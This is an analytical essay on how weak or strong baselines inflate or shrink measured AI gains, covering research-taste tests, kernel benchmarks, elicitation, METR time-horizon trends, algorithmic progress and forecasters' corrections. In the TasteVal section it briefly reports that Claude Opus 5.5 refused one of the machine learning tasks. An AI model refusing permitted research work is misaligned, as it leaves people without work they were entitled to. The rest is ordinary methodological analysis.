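### Moments when the researcher had gone wrong

Testers can also weaken a human baseline by choosing which human decisions to include. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had pursued an unproductive direction before correcting course. Claude models were given the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's actual choice was better. It preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time.

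Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher could have done better, and it states that this is not a like-for-like comparison of judgement. As a check, it also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of those.

This pattern can arise even if the model and the researcher are equally good. Suppose each picks a next step at random from the same range of quality. The model will then win 75% of the time when the researcher's choice falls in the worse half of that range, and 25% of the time when it falls in the better half. The measured rates of 64% and 20% are both a little lower. Real choices are not random or independent, so this doesn't prove that Claude was weaker, but it does show that a 64% win rate when the researcher chose poorly is compatible with Claude having no advantage.

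Claude's overall win rate depends on how common each kind of moment is. If a share p of all moments are detours and the rest are strong moves, the rate is 0.64p + 0.20(1 − p). Claude would therefore win more than half the time only if detours made up more than about 68% of the researcher's decisions. Many real moments are probably neither, and nobody has tested those.

The test is more useful for comparing models with each other. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time on the same 129 moments, so Mythos Preview's 64% suggests real improvement. Both figures depend on a judge that compares the step someone took with an untried alternative.

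### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compares AI models with a much stronger human baseline. It is meant to measure how well people and models design experiments and interpret the results, which Jaffe and Sherburn call experimental research taste. The test has eight machine learning tasks, in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning language models. The person or model under test describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back, so programming skill makes little difference.

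Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. Each expert first got 4 to 16 hours of paid time to read up on the field and write a short review. People and models then had the same limits of 40 hours of computing on one NVIDIA H100 chip and 120 hours overall. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the baseline.

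The models' scores are averages over six runs per task. Comparing an average AI run with the best human attempt favours the people. With three experts per task, the average here, a model of equal ability would beat the best of them only one time in four.

The main measure is efficiency with computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn take the final score of whichever run ended lower and check how much computing each side needed to reach it:

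efficiency ratio = (experts' computing time) / (model's computing time)

If the experts needed 40 hours to reach their final score and a model reached it in 20, the ratio is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest ratio, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

The lead looks much smaller when measured by final scores. Jaffe and Sherburn put these on a scale where the experts score 1 and a second, naive baseline scores 0. The naive baseline is a deliberately poor solution that any serious attempt should beat. Opus 5.5 scored 1.14. Improvements usually become harder to find as a project goes on, so a small lead in the final score can represent many hours of computing.

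The 1.14 also depends on the naive baseline. Suppose the experts have an error rate of 3.0% and the model has one of 2.9%. With a naive baseline of 4.0%, the model scores (4.0 − 2.9) / (4.0 − 3.0) = 1.1. With a better naive baseline of 3.2%, it scores 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. Here, the weaker baseline makes the AI's lead over people look smaller. The efficiency ratio doesn't depend on the naive baseline.

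The result also depended little on the time limit. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the ratio as if every run had stopped earlier, Opus 5.5's ratio stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for all limits from 10 to 40 hours. They saw no clear sign that the experts would overtake the models with more computing time, unlike in RE-Bench.

The size of the advantage is still uncertain. There were only eight tasks, the ratios on individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, and Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the tasks. It was also the best of 20 models, so chance may have raised its ratio a little. The 2.3 is also partly indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared Opus 5.5 with an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and converted the result using models they could compare with both Opus 5.0 and the experts. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had ratios of 1.60 and 1.72, but their confidence intervals include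 1.

The experts had some disadvantages too. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, as many researchers now do, so the test doesn't compare Opus 5.5 with a researcher who uses AI. They were also new to the system. An automated check rejected an average of 5.6 of their experiment descriptions per run, mostly for being too vague, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. The rejection rate was 69% lower in the last 10 hours of computing than in the first 10, which suggests they were still learning to write them. Rejections used no computing time, however, so they may have had little effect on the ratio.

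The tasks suit AI because each attempt gets a quick, reliable score. On versions of four tasks that hid the score, Opus 5.0's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The lower ratio is unfair to the model because the experts it is compared with worked on the normal version, and nobody has tested experts without the score. The test also leaves out choosing which problem to work on.

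With equal computing time, an expert run cost an average of $9,123, mostly in salary, while a run with Opus 5.5 cost $282. For the price of one expert attempt, a laboratory could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the best result.

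## Which baseline is the right one

In many of these cases a stronger baseline shrank the gain, which suggests a simple rule: always compare AI with the strongest baseline available. The argument for the rule has three premises:

1. A claimed gain is a claim about what AI adds.
2. What AI adds is the difference between its result and the result people would otherwise have got.
3. People would otherwise have used the best available alternative.

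If all three are true, any weaker baseline credits AI with something people would have had without it.

### Testing the premises

Most claims of a gain are claims about what AI adds, and a weak baseline can hide how little that is. *AutoTuneBench* (Chen, 2026) describes an AI-written kernel that was 10.6 times faster than a naive first draft but only 2.03 times faster than the version the AI's search started from. Only the smaller figure measures what the search achieved. A shared weak baseline need not distort a ranking of AI models, because a ranking doesn't measure what any of them adds.

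Discoveries are an exception to the idea that AI's contribution depends on what people would otherwise have used. A proof published in 1974 isn't new, even if nobody has read the paper since. The strongest baseline is still the right one for discoveries, but only because a result counts as new only if nobody has found it before.

Without AI, people often wouldn't have used the best alternative. Some don't know about it. *Review request*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, describes two projects in which a correctly configured torch.compile matched or beat hand-written kernels. Its author asks how to make that option easier for users to discover, but was still seeking criticism of the measurements, so this is only an illustration. Other people can't afford it. According to METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, from February 2025, human engineers often earn thousands of dollars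 per kernel, which is too much for a project that spends a few hundred dollars on computing.

A forecast of what users will gain from AI needs usual practice as its baseline, while advice on what to buy needs the best alternative the buyer can afford. Suppose a company's program takes 60 seconds, a free setting would cut that to 30, and an AI-written version takes 24. If nobody at the company would ever have found the setting, AI will save 36 seconds per run. But anyone advising the company should mention the setting, which saves 30 of those seconds for free. Developers who say that most people still run slow code should have some evidence for it, since that assumption makes their product look better.

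The right baseline depends on the question. Comparing a result with the strongest known method shows whether it is new, and comparing it with usual practice shows what users will gain. Comparing it with earlier AI models shows how fast AI is improving, and comparing it with the physical limit shows how much improvement is left.

### One result against four baselines

In *KernelShift*, Huang and colleagues had AI agents write kernels for Arm processors. For six of the tasks, Arm publishes hand-tuned kernels in its free KleidiAI library. The agents started from simple code that a compiler had already optimized, and they could compile, test or inspect their kernels up to 40 times per task. The best system on these six tasks was Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent framework.

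| Question | Baseline | Result for Opus 4.8's kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this new? | Arm's hand-tuned kernels | 0.70 times as fast |
| What will users gain? | Compiled simple code, for developers who use it | 19.8 times as fast |
| How fast is AI improving? | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same framework | 1.8 times as fast |
| How much is left? | Hardware limit | 30% of the maximum speed |

Opus 4.8 did not set a new standard overall, though it beat Arm's kernels on two of the six tasks.

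The 19.8-fold gain applies only to developers who would otherwise run the compiled code. The kernels in Arm's library are 28.2 times as fast as that code, so these developers would gain more by installing the library. Developers who already use it would lose speed by switching to the AI's version.

A clearer case of usual practice is llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models. Opus 4.8's kernels were on average 1.78 times as fast as the program's own, but users run the whole program rather than single kernels. When Claude Fable 5.1 rewrote 18 of llama.cpp's matrix multiplications for two language models, the new kernels were about 1.5 times as fast on their own. The models then processed prompts 1.30 to 1.57 times as fast but generated answers only 1.04 to 1.10 times as fast. Huang and colleagues left llama.cpp's fast multiplication code switched on for this comparison.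 With it off, the smaller model processed prompts at 0.46 times the normal speed on a single thread, so the AI's speedup in that test would have appeared to be 3.0 times instead of 1.4 times.

The comparison with an earlier model is the least reliable. Sonnet 4.6 belongs to a cheaper product line, so the ratio of 1.8 reflects both progress over time and a difference in price. The gap between the models also depends on the framework. On the llama.cpp kernels, Opus 4.8 led Sonnet 4.6 by a factor of 1.43 in Claude Code, but the two were about level in a minimal framework, where Sonnet 4.6's kernels were 1.5 times as fast as in Claude Code. A better measure of progress would compare successive models from one product line, each in the framework that suits it best.

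On the six Arm tasks, the hardware limit allows at most a further 3.3-fold speedup. Arm's kernels reach 43% of the limit, so at least some of that speedup is achievable. On the llama.cpp tasks, Opus 4.8 reached only 14% of the limit but still beat the existing kernels, which reached 8%.

### Weakly tested AI

A comparison can also understate a gain, even against a fair baseline. This happens when testers put too little effort into getting the AI system's best performance, a process called elicitation.

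METR's kernel study is an early example. The original KernelBench tests cost less than $1 per task and gave the models little help. METR ran the same three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, in a program that ran eight attempts at once. When one finished, the program started another from one of the results so far, chosen according to speed. GPT-4o and Claude made 300 attempts per task, and the more expensive o1 made 40. METR also gave the models documentation for the GPU programming languages.

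Better elicitation raised the average speedup from 1.05× to 1.81×, counting the fastest result from any of the three models. Adding o3-mini, a newer model, raised it only to 2.01×, a much smaller gain. METR counted a task's speedup as 1× when no attempt beat the baseline, so these averages cannot fall below 1×, whereas GPT-5.5's average in *KernelBench-Verified* did.

The baseline in METR's study was naive PyTorch code, which METR considered typical of small research groups but not of large-scale users. METR estimated that leading AI companies spent about five engineer-years optimizing each model design, whereas its own project took about four engineer-weeks. Its agents also failed to adapt FlashAttention 2, an expert-written kernel, to new requirements. The 1.81× figure therefore probably overstates what a frontier lab would have gained. It probably also understates what the models could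 do, since results were still improving after 200 to 300 attempts.

The price of optimizing a program with o3-mini was attractive for small groups. METR calculated that the optimization paid for itself if the program would run for more than about 27 hours on an H100. At a speedup of 1.81, 27 hours of work takes about 15, so the optimization cost roughly as much as 12 hours of GPU time. A stronger baseline would delay the break-even point. If torch.compile had already made the program 1.5 times faster, the AI's remaining speedup would be 1.21, and the compiled program would have to run for about 70 hours to recover that cost.

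Elicitation still matters for newer models. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI agents can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the standard test program discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action and cut off the oldest part of long conversations. The score tripled when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long conversations instead. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the test, replied that a standard setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

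The two sides are answering different questions. A common setup is reasonable for ranking models, although it may suit some better than others. But someone who wants to know what ChatGPT users can achieve should test the model with the settings ChatGPT uses. For a later model, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's settings, which also cost less to run ($19,000 compared with $26,000).

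The token limit can have a large effect too. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models from May 2025 to March 2026 much larger limits than usual. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt increased FrontierMath scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points, though the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, nearly doubling the usual limit added only 0.3 points. Newer models generally made better use of large limits, so a fixed small limit can hide part of their progress.

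Testers can also be too generous. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 answers per attempt and counted a question as solved if any answer was right. In half of the runs on the main tests, the program also gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct. Someone who doesn't already know the answer can't give that feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the larger limit added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

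### The Frontier Lag audit

Testing an outdated model is another way to underestimate AI. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how often academic papers do this. They searched the OpenAlex database for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. From 112,303 candidates, a language model selected 18,574 that had tested at least one named model on an applied task, such as medical diagnosis or coding. They then calculated, for each paper they could score:

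gap = (score of the best model available at the time of the test) − (score of the best model the paper tested)

The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew by about 4 points a year.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence, because only 18% of the papers whose full text was available said when their tests took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Assuming 365 days instead reduces the median gap to 3.83. The 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score had a median gap of 3.52, though they may not be typical.

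Testing an older model would do less harm if papers limited their conclusions to that model, but an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. Most papers also left out basic details of elicitation. Of the papers that tested a model capable of extended reasoning, only 2.2% stated in the abstract, and 21.2% in the full text, whether reasoning was switched on.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change with a better model. They also found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions had tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. An older model can be the right choice. A hospital that still uses GPT-4o needs to know how well GPT-4o performs, but that model's results don't establish the limits of AI in general.

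### What a fair comparison requires of both sides

*Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) suggests equal tuning, and also running random search with 2, 4 and 10 times the resources to show how much more computing it needs to match the new method. Chen ran a similar check on a kernel task. Random changes produced a kernel as fast as the language model's best, because both had reached the same speed limit, but only 3 of 20 random attempts were usable, compared with 11 to 14 of the model's.

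Budgets that are nominally equal must also be equal in practice. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a comparison of three automated machine learning systems given the same time limit. Two of them enforced it strictly, but the researchers' own system did not. Reporting the time each system actually used would have exposed the difference. Claims about a method's performance should also state the budget, because, as *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026) points out, a training run that stops while its error is still falling shows what the method achieves on that budget rather than the best it can do.

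A gain on one computer may not carry over to another with the same model of hardware. Chen found that one setting made a language-model server 17% faster on one of two such computers and only 0.5% faster on the other.

Equal effort is harder to arrange, because much of the work on a strong baseline happened before the test. The agents were limited to 40 steps, while Arm's engineers had no such limit when they wrote KleidiAI. In a separate test on 19 other kernels, raising the limit to 100 steps improved Sonnet 4.6's results by 23% to 25%. A developer choosing between the AI's kernels and Arm's can ignore this difference, since Arm's library already exists and is free. But the 0.70 result can't show whether Opus 4.8 is worse at writing kernels than Arm's engineers. Testing that would require giving both the same unfamiliar kernel and the same limit on effort.

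## Whether a weak but fixed baseline also distorts trends

Forecasters often care more about how fast AI systems are improving than about how good any one system is. To measure the rate of improvement, evaluators keep the same baseline for years. A weak baseline that stays the same mostly doesn't distort long-run growth in ratios, but it is much more likely to distort claims that progress has recently sped up, although many argue that it does no harm.

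### Why a constant error cancels

Suppose three successive AI models rewrite the retailer's sales program, and their versions take 20, 10 and 5 seconds. The speedups are 3, 6 and 12 against the 60-second script, and 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 against the 6-second library. The speedup doubles with each model under either baseline.

In general, if a weak baseline multiplies every result by the same factor c, a true result R is reported as c × R, and

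log(c × R) = log c + log R

On a logarithmic chart, the error raises the whole line by log c and leaves its slope alone. People usually state the slope as a doubling time:

doubling time = (time between two results) × log 2 / log(later result / earlier result)

Both results in the last ratio contain c, so it cancels.

The cancellation works only for ratios. The same three programs could instead be scored by the share of running time they save, with zero for any program slower than the baseline. They would then score 67%, 83% and 92% against the script, where progress seems to be slowing down, but 0%, 0% and 17% against the library, where it seems to have only just begun.

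The time horizon study relies on this argument. One of its main authors, writing for METR, says that the important results were the slope (one doubling every six or seven months) and the date when the trend line reaches tasks that take one working month (2030), and that the exact horizon of any single model mattered less.

A weak but fixed baseline doesn't change the slope of the trend, but it does shift the date when AI is projected to reach a given task length. If experienced staff would be five times as fast as METR's contractors, AI would reach tasks that take those staff a month 2.3 doublings later than the trend line shows (log₂ 5 = 2.3). At seven months per doubling, that is a delay of about 16 months.

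### Errors that grow with task length

The error in human times may differ between tasks. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. Suppose the recorded times are right for the shortest tasks and three times too long for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between. A true 10,000-fold rise in time horizon would then look like a 30,000-fold rise. Since log 30,000 / log 10,000 is 1.12, the measured growth rate would be about 12% too high, and a measured doubling time of 7 months would correspond to a true one of about 7.8 months. The distortion is small because the threefold error is spread over such a wide range of task lengths.

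A reanalysis of METR's data supports this. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts, tasks that few people had tried, and tasks whose length METR had to estimate because nobody succeeded. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed more, rising by 28% to 47% when failed attempts were counted.

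Stronger people may also have attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test. That would make long tasks look too short. If the people timed on the longest tasks were three times as fast as those timed on the shortest, the measured growth rate would be about 12% too low, and a measured doubling time of 7 months would really be about 6.2 months.

Recent changes in the trend are less certain. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, only an estimate, so METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. In March 2026, METR found that 80% of human attempts were within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4. With that much noise, the tasks rated longest tend to be ones whose length was overestimated. A rough correction cut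 Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but made little difference for models before Opus 4.5. METR warns that the size of this correction is very uncertain.

Cutting the newest result by 36% removes 0.64 of a doubling. If the horizon had doubled 14 times in seven years, the average doubling time would rise from 6 months to only 6.3. If it had doubled three times in the past year, the doubling time for that year would rise from 4 months to 5.1. An error that affects only the newest models barely changes the long-run trend but can account for much of an apparent acceleration.

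### Limited headroom and uneven tests

A fixed baseline also stops showing gains once no further improvement is possible. The sales program can't take less than 1 second, so after the 5-second version its speed can double only twice more. After that, the trend goes flat, however capable the next models are. Anthropic's test, in which the average speedup rose from 3 to 52, must have a limit too.

METR's test has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so the horizon calculated for the best models depends heavily on the shape of the curve METR fits. METR found that if Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. A model can therefore do strictly better and receive a lower score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues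 warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

Human time is also an uneven scale for AI progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If models' skill improved at a constant rate, their progress would appear to speed up as their horizons passed through the 2-to-30-minute range and slow down afterwards.

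A test can also favour one kind of improvement. When METR left out public tasks, most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. This was mainly because Opus 4.6 is unusually good at a handful of RE-Bench problems, which involve optimizing a program or model. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, so the skill may well be real. But a trend that depends on such tasks will rise faster than AI's other abilities for a while, and will stall once models have solved them all.

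### Human reliability as the baseline

Even a fixed baseline can change the slope if it enters the calculation as something other than a multiplier. The blog post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes replacing METR's 50% horizon with the task length at which the AI is as reliable as METR's contractors. It argues that a fixed 50% has no connection to what people can do, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. METR's curve for the contractors, extended to one-month tasks, gives them a success rate of only about 3%.

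For a task that takes people d minutes, the post writes the chance of success in a form equivalent to

chance of success = σ(a − b × log₂ d)

where a sets the reliability on very short tasks and b sets how quickly it falls as tasks get longer. Two such curves cross at

crossover length = 2^[(a of the AI − a of people) / (b of the AI − b of people)] minutes

The contractors have a = 2.55 and b = 0.39, and GPT-5 has a = 4.1 and b = 0.58. With unrounded values, the curves cross at 269 minutes. GPT-5 is more reliable than the contractors on tasks shorter than that and less reliable on longer ones. Its 50% horizon is 137 minutes, compared with 98 for the contractors.

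The crossover length doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. If both kept growing exponentially, the crossover would reach one working month in December 2026 and the 50% horizon would reach it in November 2030.

Much of the faster growth comes from the subtraction in the formula's denominator. As the AI's b approaches the human value, the denominator approaches zero and the crossover length rises sharply. Claude Opus 4.5 had a b of 0.40 against about 0.38 for people, which put the crossover at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. METR's figure for the same model was 4 hours 49 minutes. The post warns against taking the larger number literally.

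A stronger human baseline changes this result drastically. On METR's curve, the contractors complete 22% of 16-hour tasks, and METR thinks its pay scheme discouraged them from persisting. If people completed 50% of those tasks, Opus 4.5's crossover would drop to 35.9 minutes, slightly below the 39.4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. With the original baseline, Opus 4.5's crossover was a billion times longer than that model's.

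Yet assuming a stronger human baseline delayed the forecast by only seven months at most. The post predicted that AI would be more reliable than people at every task length by September 2026 based on the contractors' actual performance, by December 2026 if people completed 50% of the 16-hour tasks, and by April 2027 if they completed 80%.

These dates are less certain than their agreement suggests, because they all come from fitting a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. The evidence for preferring a hyperbola to an exponential depended heavily on which models the author included. Extrapolating b directly gives about 2029. The crossover is a sensible way to estimate when AI will match people, but it requires much better data on how often people succeed at long tasks. METR's 50% horizon is safer for measuring growth because most of the error in human times cancels.

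### Algorithmic progress

AI developers keep finding training methods that reach the same performance with less computing. Researchers measure this progress by comparing a new method with an old one:

efficiency gain = (computing the old method needs) / (computing the new method needs for the same performance)

A widely cited 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that gain by training small models with and without the main innovations. Their old method was the LSTM, a kind of neural network common in language modelling before the Transformer, the design behind today's models. The innovations they tested gave a combined gain of only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for untested innovations still left the total below 100-fold.

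Most of the discrepancy comes from scale. The LSTM falls further behind the Transformer as compute increases, so replacing one with the other gives a larger gain at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute used in 2023 and estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold, of which the switch from the LSTM to an early Transformer contributes a factor of 352.

A fixed baseline does distort the trend in an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of models that share the same improved Transformer and differ only in how much computing they use. Measured against the LSTM, the efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year, even though developers invent nothing new after the first model. The gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. The computing used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, and if the gain over the LSTM is proportional to computing raised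 to the power 0.35, that growth is enough to produce the 63%.

The exact rates are uncertain because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. The LSTM baseline may also have been poorly tuned. Gundlach and colleagues found little published advice on scaling LSTMs and concede that better settings might narrow the gap.

Keeping compute fixed avoids mistaking the effect of more compute for better methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. With 10^19 operations, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model recipes a 3.7-fold gain. That is little compute by current standards, so the 3.7-fold figure leaves out any benefit that appears only in larger models.

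Forecasts of what happens when AI automates AI research depend on whether algorithmic improvements work at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the usual model, in which capability equals algorithm quality multiplied by computing power, so making algorithms ten times better gives ten times the capability. If the improvements work only at large scale, however, a sudden leap in algorithms would bring limited gains until developers had enough computing power to take advantage of it.

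### A past trend as the baseline

Anyone who claims that progress has accelerated is comparing recent growth with earlier growth, so the earlier trend is the baseline. That baseline is weak if the earlier period was unusually slow.

Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other fits give 4 to 10 times, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

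gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that OpenAI had spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, and that two years' worth of ordinary research then paid off at once. The record fits this account. As Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

A company that is catching up can look just like one whose research is accelerating. Suppose a company's research would normally lower loss by 0.05 a year, but technical problems limit the fall to 0.02 a year for three years. When the company fixes the problems, it gains the missing 0.09 on top of the usual 0.05. Loss falls by 0.14 that year, seven times the previous rate, although research never sped up. Later results can help distinguish the two explanations, because a catch-up ends once the company has used its backlog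 of ideas. gw presents the catch-up as the explanation to rule out first, not as an established fact.

In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented a second past trend, Anthropic's, in response to OpenAI's release. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies test on different text, so their losses can't be compared directly.

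Loss also doesn't capture most of the gains from the later stage of training, in which models practise on tasks and learn from the results. That stage greatly improved capability while barely changing loss, which makes progress before 2026 look slower than it was. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index shows a break in early 2026 like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer, which affects test scores but not loss. The sevenfold figure therefore describes one part of AI progress at one company.

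Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But the timing of the acceleration depends on which company's past is used as the baseline. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company separately on the Epoch index and found that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people attributed Anthropic's speedup to AI agents helping with research. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have got the same one-off boost from reasoning training as OpenAI, only later, and points out that the frontier as a whole is not moving at four times its original rate.

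Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had compared itself with its own past and found no significant speed-up. Its internal capability index had risen steadily even though AI was writing most of its production code, and the company attributed one above-trend model to extra computing and investment. AI may still have contributed to the steady trend, because progress might have slowed without it.

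## How forecasters can discount a gain over a weak baseline

Forecasters usually can't rerun the test behind a claimed gain, but they can still make a rough correction in five steps:

1. Find out what the AI was compared with, including the version and settings.
2. Find or estimate the baseline gap on the same kind of task.
3. Divide the claimed gain by the gap.
4. Widen the margin of error, because the gap is uncertain too.
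5. Work out how much of the whole job the gain applies to.

### A threefold speedup, corrected

Suppose a paper reports that an AI-written kernel performs one step of a training run 3 times as fast as eager PyTorch. Poddar and colleagues found that compiled PyTorch was 1.43 times as fast as eager on complete models. Dividing 3 by 1.43 gives a speedup of about 2.1 over compiled PyTorch.

Errors in ratios combine on a logarithmic scale. If the reported speedup is right to within a factor of 1.2, the gap is right to within a factor of 1.5, and the two errors are independent, the corrected speedup is right to within a factor of

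exp(√[(ln 1.2)² + (ln 1.5)²]) ≈ 1.56

which gives a range from 1.3 to 3.3.

The last step uses Amdahl's law, a formula from 1967 for how much a program gains when one part of it gets faster:

overall speedup = 1 / [(1 − f) + f / s]

Here f is the part's share of the running time and s is its speedup. If the step takes 40% of the training run, a speedup of 2.1 makes the whole run about 1.27 times faster, with a range from 1.11 to 1.38. Without the discount, the estimate would have been 1.36. The discount lowers the step's speedup by 30% but the overall speedup by only 7%, because the other 60% of the run is unaffected.

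The 40% must be the step's share of a run that already uses the strong baseline. Suppose it instead came from a 100-hour eager run, in which the step takes 40 hours. Compiling that step cuts it to 28 hours and the run to 88. The AI's kernel cuts the step to 13.3 hours and the run to 73.3, so its real speedup over the compiled run is 1.20x.

For language models, 40% is far too high. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, measured the share of running time spent on operations that expert-written kernels don't already handle well. It was 9% to 17% for language models, 46% to 55% for an image classifier, and 42% to 58% for a recommender system.

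They also had GPT-5.6 write kernels and compared them with the fastest of three baselines. It achieved verified speedups on 22 of 56 tasks, with a median of 1.235. If it won equally often on the operations in a language model, the saving would be

share of running time × 22/56 × (1 − 1/1.235)

or about 0.7% to 1.3% of the total. The table in the paper gives 1.3% to 2.5%, but those figures match the higher success rate and speedup that Agarwal and colleagues measured on recommender kernels. For running the recommender itself, they project a saving of 8.6%.

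Amdahl's law assumes that the new kernel leaves the rest of the program unchanged, which isn't always true. Poddar and colleagues had separate kernel timings for 126 problems. In 37 of them, at least one kernel gained more than 3% on its own but the complete program gained nothing worthwhile. One kernel was 30.75 times faster in isolation, but the program containing it ran slightly slower than before.

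### When averages can be divided

Dividing one average by another is exact if both are geometric means over the same tasks, on the same hardware and with the same input sizes and number format. Poddar and colleagues timed all 100 tasks at Level 2 of KernelBench against both baselines. Their kernels were 1.79 times faster than eager PyTorch. Dividing that by the gap of 1.56 gives 1.15, which matches the speedup they measured against compiled code.

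At Level 3 the same division gives 1.09, but the measured figure is 1.07. The whole difference comes from 11 of the 50 tasks, which have no eager timings and count as no gain in the average against compiled code.

An average gap can also be badly wrong for a single kernel. Across the single operations at Level 1, compiled PyTorch was 1.22 times as fast as eager, which would reduce a claimed speedup of 3 over eager to about 2.5. But Agarwal and colleagues found that compiled code was about 4 times as fast as eager for embedding lookups, which fetch rows from a large table. A kernel for that operation with the same claimed speedup would be slower than compiled code.

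### Past corrections as a reference class

When nobody has measured the gap, corrections to similar claims can provide a starting estimate. The table lists cases where the gains over both baselines are known and expressed as ratios.

| Field | Result | Source | Gain over first baseline | Gain over stronger baseline | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU kernels | GPT-5.5, KernelBench Level 2 | Zhang and colleagues | 1.67 | 0.88 | 1.9 |
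| GPU kernels | CompoundingKernel | Qu and colleagues | 11.2 | 4.47 | 2.5 |
| Arm kernels | Claude Opus 4.8 | Huang and colleagues | 19.8 | 0.70 | 28 |
| Training optimizers | Best rivals to AdamW | Wen and colleagues | 2 | 1.1 to 1.4 | 1.4 to 1.8 |
| Fluid equations | DeepONet | McGreivy and Hakim | 24 | 0.16 | 150 |
| Fluid equations | Fourier neural operator | McGreivy and Hakim | up to 1,000 | 7 | about 140 |
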